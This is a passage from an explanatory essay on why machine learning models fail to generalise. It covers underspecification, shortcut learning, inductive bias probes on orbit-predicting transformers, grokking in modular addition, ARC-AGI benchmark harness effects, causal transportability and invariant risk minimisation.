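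The differences were easier to notice in a language model. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, from five random seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 resulting models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the ordinary test. The researchers then tested the models on sentences in which the pronoun might refer to someone named by occupation, such as a doctor, and the wording made the answer clear without any assumption about gender. They measured how closely each model's tendency to link "she" with an occupation followed the real share of women in that job. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and more accurate models did not consistently have higher or lower correlations. So a model could do the task well without relying heavily on the stereotype, but developers could not tell from the ordinary test which models did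 so.

They found the same thing in a medical system. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in how the last stage of training began, but their performance varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Two models' stated probabilities were almost equally reliable on the four familiar camera types, but their reliability differed markedly on the fifth.

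D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check a specific behaviour that the developer needs, such as working accurately with a new camera. These tests help only if the developer can specify that behaviour. The researchers' findings also mean that a stress test's result applies only to the trained model tested, so a developer who retrains the system with a new seed should run the test again.

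### Shortcuts in vision-language models

The systems in these studies learned narrow tasks from fairly small sets of labelled examples. Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, learn from much larger and more varied collections. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether these models still rely on misleading cues. For example, a model may answer that it is raining because a picture contains an umbrella, even though the sun is plainly out.

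The researchers started with 11,225 benchmark questions that the model GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out the errors that a misleading cue seemed to explain. The researchers then generated new pictures with and without each cue, and kept a question only if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points. This left 124 questions, each with a different cue.

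Fifteen models answered the 124 questions, and the best scored 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. On ordinary questions from the same benchmarks, the models scored between 64% and 85%. The scores below chance are less surprising because the researchers had deliberately collected questions that GPT-4o got wrong, and similar models tend to make similar mistakes. The questions represent only about 1% of GPT-4o's errors, though such strict selection must have missed other errors caused by shortcuts. The study therefore shows that broad training had not eliminated shortcuts in these models, some of which were among the best of early 2025, but it doesn't show how often shortcuts cause errors in everyday use. Newer models may do better.

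Instructing GPT-4o to look out for misleading cues and describe them before answering raised its score from 16% to 42%. Fine-tuning helped much more. When Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on generated pictures containing some of the cues, its score on questions with different cues rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its score on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to attend to the whole scene, and that it had previously relied on shortcuts to answer some ordinary questions correctly. It may also have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which was wrong in all its new training examples. That would explain both the gain and the loss even if the model understood the pictures no better than before. Adding ordinary questions to the fine-tuning data gave a compromise, with 64.8% on the misleading questions and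 74.5% on the ordinary ones.

### What corrections need to know

Researchers have developed many methods for removing a shortcut once they know what it is. Most begin by grouping the training data by both the correct answer and the cue. The first hospital's data forms four groups: 4,750 ill patients with the mark, 250 ill patients without it, 250 healthy patients with it and 4,750 healthy patients without it.

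Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer of a network on a balanced sample. If the hospital takes 250 patients from each group, the mark gives the correct answer for half of them and the shadow still does for 85%, so the best rule follows the shadow. Group distributionally robust optimization instead trains the model to do as well as possible on the group where it performs worst. A model that follows the mark scores 0% in the two small groups, while one that follows the shadow scores 85% in every group.

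Both methods need someone to record which scans have the mark. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five correction methods under conditions closer to those in medicine, with little data and very few exceptions to the shortcut. Four of the five needed group labels. Delzer and Bender also tried to find the groups automatically by clustering maps of the image regions that had influenced each decision, but this worked poorly for complex cues and very small groups.

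The exception was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which changes images just enough to reverse the model's answer, then adds them to the training data to break the link between cue and answer. If erasing the mark changes the answer from "ill" to "healthy", the model was relying on the mark, although the altered scan still needs a correct label. Delzer and Bender found this method the most consistently effective, but Bender helped invent it, so an independent comparison would be useful. They also note that in some earlier comparisons, ordinary training did as well as the best corrections.

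Even a developer who knows the shortcut may struggle to tell whether she has removed it. Suppose she sets aside 200 patients from the first hospital to choose between corrected models. The mark will be wrong for only about ten of them, and she can't use the other 190 to tell a model that follows the mark from a very good model of the disease. With ten cases, Hoeffding's margin of error is 43 percentage points. Delzer and Bender found that having so few of these cases made the choice of models and settings unreliable. A large network can also memorise the few exceptions in its training data and keep using the shortcut for everyone else.

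### When a background cue is good evidence

Grass makes it more likely that a large brown animal is a cow, and people use such evidence too. Geirhos and colleagues point out that people react faster to objects in their usual surroundings, although people cope much better than networks when those surroundings are missing. The researchers also accept that the intended solution to a task is a matter of human judgement. Classifying every background cue as a shortcut and removing it would therefore be a mistake.

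The scanner mark is a shortcut only because it stops working at some hospitals. If every hospital that bought the system used its scanners as the first one did, the mark would still be right for 95% of patients, and a model that relied on the shadow instead would make three times as many mistakes. The mark is the better cue at any hospital where it is right more than 85% of the time. If some hospitals resemble the first and others the second, and the developer has to choose one cue for all of them, the mark gives more correct answers overall as long as more than about 78% of patients attend hospitals like the first. She might still prefer the shadow, because the mark would give patients at the other hospitals answers no better than a coin toss.

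Disease prevalence is also good evidence at a hospital where it is known. The network that Zech and colleagues trained had in effect learned the prevalence at two sources, but this was useless in Indiana. A developer can keep prevalence separate from the other evidence by training the model on groups with equal prevalence and letting each hospital supply its own prevalence.

A cue can also be reliable everywhere but unavailable when people need the answer. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious patches of skin. The ink was good evidence, and may even have reflected things the doctor could see and the camera could not. A system that gives a second opinion after a doctor has examined the patient could reasonably use it, but one that helps decide which patients should see a doctor will receive photographs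 without ink.

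## Predicting instances compared with learning the rule

Removing every shortcut from the training data doesn't guarantee that a model learns the rule. Suppose a developer wants a program that can add. There are 10,000 questions that ask for the sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. She trains the program on 7,000 of them, and it does well on the other 3,000. The program could still be doing any of three things.

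### Recall, patchwork and rule

A program that answers addition problems correctly may be recalling similar cases. If 38 + 47 was in the training data, the program can answer 47 + 38 by finding the same two numbers in the other order.

A model may have a patchwork of local heuristics, rules of thumb that each work for some questions. One might give a last digit of 5 when the two numbers end in 7 and 8. Another might give a total in the eighties when one number is in the high forties and the other is in the high thirties. Together they give 85 for 47 + 38, but they don't help with 470 + 380.

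Or it may have the general rule, which is to add the units, carry if necessary, and add the tens.

The held-out test can't distinguish these well, because most of the 3,000 questions closely resemble some of the 7,000. Other tests can:

- She can hold out every question whose answer is between 80 and 89. A program that relies on recall has no such answers to recall.
- She can check whether the answers are consistent with one another. Adding 12 to the program's answer for 30 + 9 should give the same total as adding 9 to its answer for 12 + 30. A patchwork may give two different totals, and she doesn't need to know the right one to notice.
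- She can set a new task that depends on the same rule, such as finding the number that makes 85 when added to 38. A program that has the rule should need only a few examples of the new task.
- She can look inside the network and try to work out what it computes.

A program can also fail these tests for reasons unrelated to the rule, such as making occasional slips or losing track of its earlier work.

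### A network that predicts orbits

Johannes Kepler's rule that each planet follows an ellipse, with the sun at one focus, was enough to predict the planets' positions. Isaac Newton's laws of motion and gravitation explained the ellipses and also apply to things Kepler's rule doesn't cover, such as a falling apple.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's laws. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, one of the symbols that a language model reads and writes. Then they trained a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, to predict the next token.

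The network predicted orbits extremely well, even in solar systems outside its training data. Its R², the share of the variation in the true positions that its predictions accounted for, was above 0.9999. For predictions one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than it would have been if every prediction had assumed the planet hadn't moved.

In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's next position depends on the system's current state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Other quantities, such as the force on the planet, depend on the same state. If the network learned to predict orbits by working out this state, it should quickly learn to predict these quantities too.

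### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues turned this idea into a general test called an inductive bias probe. In one of their simpler examples, a walker moves along a line with five positions. The walker starts at position 1 and at each step moves left or right or stays put. A network is given only the list of moves and learns to predict the next move. The lists "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2, so a network that keeps track of the position should treat them alike.

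The probe has five steps:

1. The researchers choose the state that the network ought to be using, which here is the walker's position.
2. They label each position 0 or 1 at random and make a small data set of 100 lists of moves, each with the label of its final position.
3. They fine-tune a copy of the trained network on those 100 examples and record its answers for other lists.
4. They repeat this with new random labels until they have 100 fine-tuned copies.
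5. They compare the answers across all the copies. Two lists that end at the same position should get the same answer from nearly every copy. Two lists that end at different positions should often get different answers.

The probe measures which inputs the network treats as equivalent when it has little data to learn from. It doesn't score individual answers as right or wrong, because a small data set may be compatible with several answers.

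The transformer always predicted a legal next move for the walker. But on a scale from 0 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect), it scored only 0.48 for treating lists of moves that ended at the same position alike, and 0.68 for telling different positions apart. An LSTM, an older kind of network that updates its memory after each move, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Both networks learned from the same kind of data, so the difference came from their design and training.

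For the orbits, the researchers used random weighted sums of the numbers that describe a solar system's state instead of 0s and 1s, because those numbers are continuous. They compared the network with an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

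They also tested networks that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. The transformer's top-ranked move was legal 99.9% of the time, but its probe scores were only 0.70 and 0.62. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, the board it produced was often wrong but still allowed exactly the right set of legal moves. The network had apparently kept enough information about the board to find the legal moves, which was all its training had required.

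A network with a low probe score can still have learned something useful. The researchers also trained the Othello transformer to judge which colour had more pieces on the board, and it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the same network without earlier training on Othello. Learning to predict moves had therefore helped a great deal with a new question about the board, even though the probe showed only a weak preference for using the board as the state.

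### The wrong laws of gravity

The most striking test concerned the force itself. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A planet that moves twice as far away feels a quarter of the force.

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the orbit network to predict forces in our own solar system, using 1% of the true forces as examples, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force on a larger set of 10,000 solar systems. To see what law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. Two of them were:

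F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

The first formula doesn't include distance, and neither do two of the others. It also implies that the force on any planet is less than twice the force on any other, because the cosine of a cosine always lies between 0.54 and 1.

These formulas shouldn't be read as laws stored inside the network, because a formula search always returns a formula, even when the predictions follow no simple law. The search method does not explain the wrong formulas, though, since it recovered Newton's law in all five samples when it was run on the oracle's predictions.

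The task might still have been unfair, since a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the network could hardly infer that mass from the orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. The masses within a system don't change, so the network only had to learn how the force varied with distance. They also trained a new network on pairs of bodies whose masses came from the same range. This time the search returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ, in which the force decreases with distance, but at the wrong rate.

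A smaller test used three language models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force values for ten of them, and had to predict the rest. The prompt described the orbit but didn't say that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although these models could no doubt have stated Newton's law if asked. The test covered only five solar systems per model, and newer models may do better.

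### Three changes to the network

The orbit network failed to discover the physical law behind its data even after seeing 20 billion tokens. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blamed the network's inductive biases rather than a general inability of transformers to discover such laws from data. They changed three of those biases.

The first concerned space. Neighbouring bins cover neighbouring regions, but when training starts, the network treats their tokens as no more related than any other two. Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa's team had released and found that it had only partly learned which bins were near which. Inside the network, a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clumps. A network that can't represent distances accurately is unlikely to learn a law that depends on distance. Using fewer bins helped, because each bin then appeared more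 often in the data. In a simpler experiment with waves, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for the network to learn an equally good spatial map. Liu and colleagues removed the problem by giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

This made a second problem worse. To predict far ahead, the network has to treat its own predictions as observations, so small errors accumulate. In some runs, the planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. The network had trained only on correct past positions, so its own slightly wrong ones were a distribution shift. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught it to cope with such errors. Vafa's team had found that bins worked better than ordinary numbers, but with the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers worked better.

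These two changes produced a network that had learned Kepler's approach. The third change was to shorten the context, the stretch of past positions that the network can use. If the time step Δt is short, a planet's next position is approximately

2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the effect of gravity. A network that is given only two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long stretch of the orbit, so it needs something like the last term to predict well.

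Liu and colleagues then tested how accurately a weighted sum of the network's internal activity could recover different quantities, with accuracy measured by R².

| | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The same architecture, trained on the same orbits, learned to represent either forces or ellipses depending on how much of the past it was given as input. This is strong evidence that the earlier failure was not a limit of transformers in general. It also fits the no-free-lunch theorems, since the orbits alone did not determine which description the network would learn.

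But the Newtonian network predicted distant positions less accurately than the Keplerian one, because an ellipse fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. A developer choosing by prediction scores would have picked the Keplerian network. Liu and colleagues could tell that a context of two positions would suit Newton's law because they already knew the law, but someone studying an unknown process would not know which context length to choose.

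Their version of the problem was also easier. In the data set they describe, gravity is equally strong in every solar system, whereas the suns in the earlier experiment varied tenfold in mass. If that strength varied, the network would need at least three positions to determine the next one, because two would not show how strongly the sun was pulling.

The two teams also used different tests. Liu and colleagues showed that information about the force was present in the network, but this doesn't prove that the network would use it in a new task. Vafa and colleagues had already warned that such a method can't show which of several quantities that can be read from a network it relies on. Liu and colleagues speculate that learning the underlying mechanism is necessary for predicting cases far outside the training data. Adding a second sun would be a good test of this, because the planet would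 no longer follow an ellipse but would still obey Newton's law.

### Addition on a clock

In at least one case, researchers have looked inside a network and found a general rule that nobody had designed into it. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add on a larger version of the 19-hour clock. This one has 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 is 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions.

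The model soon answered all the training questions correctly but did badly on questions it had not seen, so it had memorised the answers. Nothing seemed to change for thousands more passes through the data. Then, after about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the unseen questions rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late generalisation "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the trained network was computing. An ordinary 12-hour clock shows the idea. Nine o'clock is a turn of 270 degrees and five hours is a turn of 150, which makes 420 degrees. That is one full circle plus 60 degrees, so the hand points to 2. The network adds in a similar way:

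1. It converts each of the two numbers, a and b, into a position on a circle, which it represents by a sine and a cosine.
2. It combines these with the formulas that schoolchildren learn for the sine and cosine of a sum, which gives the position of a + b.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes the cosine of the angle between a + b and c. This is largest when they coincide, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

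On a single circle, some wrong answers are hard to separate from the correct one. The network therefore used five circles, on which each step of one hour turns the hand by 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of a full turn. On the first circle, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998, almost the same as the 1 for the correct answer. Adding the cosines from all five circles with equal weights gives that wrong answer about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct one.

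The best evidence for this account came from removing parts of the computation. The network did no better than chance when the researchers removed the five frequencies, but slightly better than the intact network when they removed the other 95% of frequencies. This is more convincing than finding that a quantity can be read from the network, because it shows that the network depends on those five frequencies.

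The network also improved more gradually than its test score suggested. Nanda and colleagues found that it first memorised the answers, then slowly built the circular method alongside them, and finally lost the memorised answers. The test score jumped only in the last phase. Weight decay, a training penalty that pushes the weights towards zero, removed the memorised answers. Without this or a similar pressure, the network did not grok. As in the orbit experiments, the rule came from the data together with an inductive bias.

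*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing the training settings led networks to learn a qualitatively different method for modular addition.

The setting was also unusually favourable. Each of the 113 numbers was a separate symbol that appeared many times in training, and the unseen questions only paired familiar symbols in new ways. The network learned a rule that works for every pair of these numbers, but it has no input for the number 200 and would need retraining to add on a clock with 150 hours.

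### Changing the problem

Nobody has worked out the algorithm of a large language model in comparable detail, so researchers often change a problem and see whether the model can still solve it. For example, a model might be asked, "Priya picks 12 apples on Monday and twice as many on Tuesday. How many does she have?" If it answers 36 but fails when 12 becomes 17, it was probably recalling the original problem. If it fails only when the question also mentions that five of the apples are small, it may be following a rule of thumb that every number in a question belongs in the calculation.

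In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues turned school mathematics problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers. The models of the time generally did worse when the numbers changed, and much worse when a question included an irrelevant detail. This was good evidence that high scores on the original problems exaggerated those models' ability to reason, but it is not evidence about models released two years later.

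In 2025, Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues asked whether chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, was a "mirage". They trained small models from scratch on artificial puzzles about transforming letters. The models' written reasoning broke down when the type of puzzle, its length or its format differed from the training examples. Training from scratch let the researchers control everything the models saw, which is impossible with a commercial model. But a small model trained only on letter puzzles may fail because it lacks experience that a large model has. The clock network was also a small model trained from scratch, and it learned a general rule, so neither result shows what a large model has learned.

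A model that has learned the right method can still score lower on altered problems. If it makes a slip in 2% of its steps, it will solve about 94% of three-step problems but only 85% of eight-step ones. Asking each question several times can help distinguish random slips from a faulty rule of thumb. Random slips will usually occur in different places, so the most common answer will often be right, whereas a model with a faulty rule will tend to repeat the same mistake. The added details may also be misleading. A person might subtract the small apples too, because most facts in school problems are there for a reason.

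OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) states that its model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Recall can't explain such a result, because no training data could have included a known solution to an open problem. This is the company's own claim, and success on one hard problem doesn't show how reliably the model solves altered versions of easy ones. Still, the result makes it much harder to defend the general claim that language models only repeat what they have seen.

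### Inferring a rule from a few instances

The ARC-AGI benchmarks test whether a system can infer a new rule from a few instances. In the original version, introduced in 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule, such as "fill in every closed shape", turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answers to old puzzles helps little.

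The counting argument also applies to ARC-AGI puzzles, so people can agree on an answer only because they share expectations, for example about objects and shapes. The designers rely on these shared expectations by using only what they call core knowledge. ARC-AGI therefore tests both whether a system can reason and whether it has inductive biases like those of people.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these benchmarks, reports that scores on the first version stayed below 20% until 2024. The winners of that year's competition, which limited entrants' computing power, reached 55.5%. The best systems in the 2025 competition, which used a harder second version, repeatedly proposed solutions and checked them against feedback before settling on an answer, much as a person would test a guess about the rule on the examples before using it.

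*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a third version, made up of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisation's report on its previous competition, lists exploration, planning and memory among the new abilities these games require. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people, so trying everything is a poor strategy.

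The foundation reported that humans could solve all the games, a score of 100%, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. OpenAI estimated from the game records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, so the 100% is not a typical person's score.

Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another on unpublished games. The set-ups differed in their harness, the software that passes each state of the game to the model and returns the model's chosen action.

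ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models. A model can carry forward notes it writes down, but it loses the rest of its reasoning between requests. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

OpenAI had described the effect in July, when it examined the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the history when it exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in finding fault with the test, but ARC Prize's results with Astra later showed a similar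 effect.

Those results also suggest that memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points above its best score in the Standard one. So most of its failures in the Standard harness probably came from losing what it had already worked out about a game.

The 62.7% score is fairer for comparing companies, while the 99.9% score is closer to what a customer would get from a product with these features switched on. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

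Astra also learned the games quickly. In the Provider Adapter harness at its highest reasoning setting, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI systems even after the systems could finish the games.

Its notes and programs partly show how it did this. It wrote down the mechanics of a game as compact logical rules, with a shorthand for objects, positions and planned moves. In a separate set-up where it could run code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze, then others to handle combat and moving guards. It also wrote one to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. This is much closer to inferring a rule than to recalling similar cases, although a set of rules that works for one game may still be a patchwork.

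Astra could choose what to observe. If two rules fitted everything it had seen so far, it could try an action for which they predicted different results. The orbit network had to learn from the trajectories the researchers supplied, which fitted both a rule based on ellipses and one based on forces.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence, and it notes that the games have deterministic mechanics and fixed goals. The games are therefore controlled environments, even if they are unfamiliar to the player. A single well-chosen action can rule out a wrong hypothesis, because the same action in the same state always has the same result. In a kitchen or a hospital, people may need to test a rule many times before they can tell whether a prediction failed because the rule was wrong or because of bad luck.

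## Causal knowledge and transfer to a new setting

Astra could find out what caused what by trying actions in its games. Causal knowledge matters for transfer because a correlation can change from one setting to the next while the mechanism behind it stays the same.

### A diagram with three variables

Suppose the pickers in the first orchard drop some of the apples, dropped apples often bruise, and the pickers put most bruised apples in blue crates. A causal diagram shows this with an arrow from each cause to its direct effect:

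dropped → bruised → blue crate

The pickers drop 20% of the apples. A dropped apple has an 80% chance of bruising and any other apple has a 5% chance, so 20% of all apples are bruised. The pickers put 90% of bruised apples and 10% of sound ones in blue crates. Of 1,000 apples, 180 bruised ones and 80 sound ones end up there, so an apple in a blue crate has a 69% chance of being bruised.

In the second orchard, the pickers choose crates at random, so an apple in a blue crate has only a 20% chance of being bruised, like any other apple. The way apples bruise has not changed, so a dropped apple still has an 80% chance of being bruised.

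The correlation can also change even if the pickers keep using the crates in the same way. If the pickers in the first orchard stop dropping apples, only 5% of apples are bruised, and the chance that an apple in a blue crate is bruised falls from 69% to 32%. A change in any arrow in the diagram, or in how often pickers drop apples, can alter the correlation.

The diagram also shows the difference between observing a variable and setting it. If the developer sees an apple in a blue crate, the chance that it is bruised is 69%. If she picks an apple at random and puts it in a blue crate herself, the chance stays at 20%, because crates don't bruise apples. Researchers write these probabilities as P(bruised | blue) and P(bruised | do(blue)), where "do" means someone sets the variable from outside.

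A cue can be reliable without causing the answer. Brown patches and blue crates are both effects of bruising, but the patches come from a chemical reaction that works the same way in nearly every orchard.

### The transport formula

Suppose a trial in one city finds that an exercise programme raises a mobility score by 10 points in young patients and 30 points in old ones. In that city 80% of patients are young, so the average gain is 14 points. A second city, where only 30% of patients are young, wants to know what to expect. The transport formula gives the answer:

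P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome, z is the age group and the asterisk marks the new city. In words, take the chance of each outcome under the treatment for each age group in the trial, weight it by that group's share of patients in the new city, and add up the results. The same weighting works for average gains:

First city: (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 30) = 14 points

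Second city: (0.3 × 10) + (0.7 × 30) = 24 points

The correction for disease prevalence at the two hospitals worked similarly. It kept the test's sensitivity and specificity and replaced only the share of patients who were ill.

The calculation needs several assumptions:

1. Patients of the same age respond to the programme in the same way in both cities. The cities can differ in other ways, but not in anything else that changes the response within an age group.
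2. The trial measured the effect in each age group without bias, and it included every age group that the second city has.
3. The second city knows the ages of the patients who will take part, and it will run the same programme.
4. The programme doesn't affect the variable used for grouping. Exercise can't change anyone's age, but it could change their fitness, so grouping patients by their fitness after the programme would give the wrong answer.

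Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl developed transportability, a general theory of which causal diagrams allow an effect found in one setting to be transferred to another. Cartwright's conditions for an effect to keep its size were that both settings have the same causal laws and the same mix of groups. The formula for transferring an effect works even if the mix differs, but only if the causal laws are the same.

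The formula also needs the right groups. Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, argues that a treatment usually works only with a "support team" of other factors, and that the two settings must match in their mix of these factors. Suppose the old patients in the trial gained more only because a nurse visited them at home, and the second city has no such nurses. If its old patients gain 10 points, the true average there is 10, and the formula's answer of 24 is further off than the uncorrected 14.

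Researchers often deal with the problem of transfer by listing features of the people they studied. Cartwright's example is an American experiment that helped poor families move to better neighbourhoods. The researchers warned against applying its results to families who differed in their housing, surroundings or reasons for moving. Cartwright calls this list a "potpourri" and asks why it leaves out the location of the cities in the experiment.

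### Learning which relations are stable

With the transport formula, a person has to decide which relations stay the same. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way for an algorithm to find them by comparing several training environments. For example, 80% of the cows in one country's photographs might stand on grass and 90% in another's. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation, pools all the photographs and reduces the average error, so it may well use the grass to identify cows. But the difference between 80% and 90% is a clue that the link between cows and grass isn't stable. Developers usually remove such clues when they shuffle data from different environments together.

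The paper's main example has the same structure as the apple diagram, with a cause, an answer and an effect of the answer, but here all three are numbers. Let σ² measure the random variation in the cause and in the answer. The best rule that uses both cues gives the cause a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and the effect a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). In an environment where σ² is 10, the weights are 0.09 and 0.91. Where σ² is 0.1, they are reversed. A rule that uses only the cause gives it a weight of 1 in every environment.

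Invariant risk minimisation looks for features of this stable kind. It divides the model into a part that computes features and a classifier that turns them into an answer. The same classifier must be the best possible one for those features in every training environment, and among the features that meet this condition, the method selects those with the lowest error. The practical version turns the condition into a penalty, which grows if rescaling the model's scores would reduce the error in any one environment.

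Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimisation on handwritten digits, which the model had to sort into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). They flipped a quarter of the labels, so the shape of a digit gave the right answer only 75% of the time. They also coloured the digits red or green. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. A model trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test. With invariant risk minimisation the scores were 70.8% and 66.9%, not far below the 73.0% scored by a model that saw the digits in grey. The method should also stop a model from relying on cues like the scanner mark.

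### When the method fails

In that test, one unstable cue varied across two training environments. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied what happens with more such cues. They assumed unlimited data from each environment and divided the features into stable ones and "environmental" ones, whose relation to the label can vary.

If the observed data are a linear mixture of these features, the method succeeds when there are more training environments than environmental features, because any useful rule that meets its condition then ignores the environmental features. With the same number of environments or fewer, some rule that uses environmental features meets the condition and has a lower training error than the best rule based on stable features alone, so the method selects that rule.

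Two unstable cues can combine into one that looks stable across the training data. Suppose that in one orchard, bruised apples score 3 points higher than sound ones on cue A and 1 point higher on cue B. In a second orchard, they score 1 point higher on A and 3 points higher on B. Each cue varies between orchards, but their sum is 4 points higher for bruised apples in both, so it looks stable (if the cues are equally noisy in both). In a new orchard where bruised apples score 2 points lower on each cue, the sum is 4 points lower, the reverse of the training pattern. A third training orchard with a difference of 2 on A and 0 on B would have revealed the problem, since no weighted sum of the two cues gives the same difference in all three. But a photograph may have thousands of unstable features, and ruling out their misleading combinations in this way could take data from thousands of orchards,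 which no developer has.

More environments may not help if the relation between features and data isn't linear. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a model that uses only stable features on cases close to the training data and the rule from ordinary training everywhere else. With 100 environmental features, this model can agree with one that relies only on stable features everywhere on all but about four in a million training cases, and the method's penalty barely changes. In a sufficiently different setting, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model on nearly every case, and it is almost always wrong if the unstable cues reverse strongly enough.

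The proof shows that such a model exists and that the method doesn't rule it out, but not that training would find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that this can't happen if the training environments cover nearly all possible ones, but ordinary training could then be expected to do just as well. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* also proves that the practical version of the method can miss the stable relation even in very simple problems and end up worse than ordinary training.

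### Comparisons with ordinary training

Domain-generalisation methods learn from several environments in order to work in an unseen one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight of these methods with ordinary training on seven collections of images. The two researchers, who had both worked on invariant risk minimisation, hid one environment at a time for testing and trained 45,900 networks in all.

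No method beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. When each method's settings were chosen using held-out data from the training environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0%, invariant risk minimisation 66.0% and the best method 67.2%.

The results depended heavily on the choice of settings. On the coloured digits, averaged over all three environments, invariant risk minimisation scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0% with settings chosen on held-out data from the training environments. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings with data from the test environment instead, the scores were 70.2% and 58.5%. Colour predicts the label well in most of the training environments, so settings that let the model use colour score well on held-out data from them. A developer who doesn't yet have data from the new environment can only choose settings with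 data from the training environments.

Ordinary training had still not solved the problem, as it scored only 47.2% on wildlife photographs from unfamiliar locations. Arjovsky and colleagues had already suggested why it is hard to beat. People label most image collections by looking at the pictures, and they tend to agree about what a cow looks like wherever the picture was taken. This makes the relation between the whole picture and its label the same everywhere, so a model with enough capacity and varied data can learn it without a special method. The explanation doesn't apply to an X-ray labeled from a later biopsy.

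The comparison gave similar results in 2025 and 2026. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found no alternative training objective that was significantly better than ordinary training overall, and several were significantly worse in one of its two settings. The best alternative gained 0.8 points, which could have been chance. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) reports that combining several models often brings substantial gains where the special methods don't.

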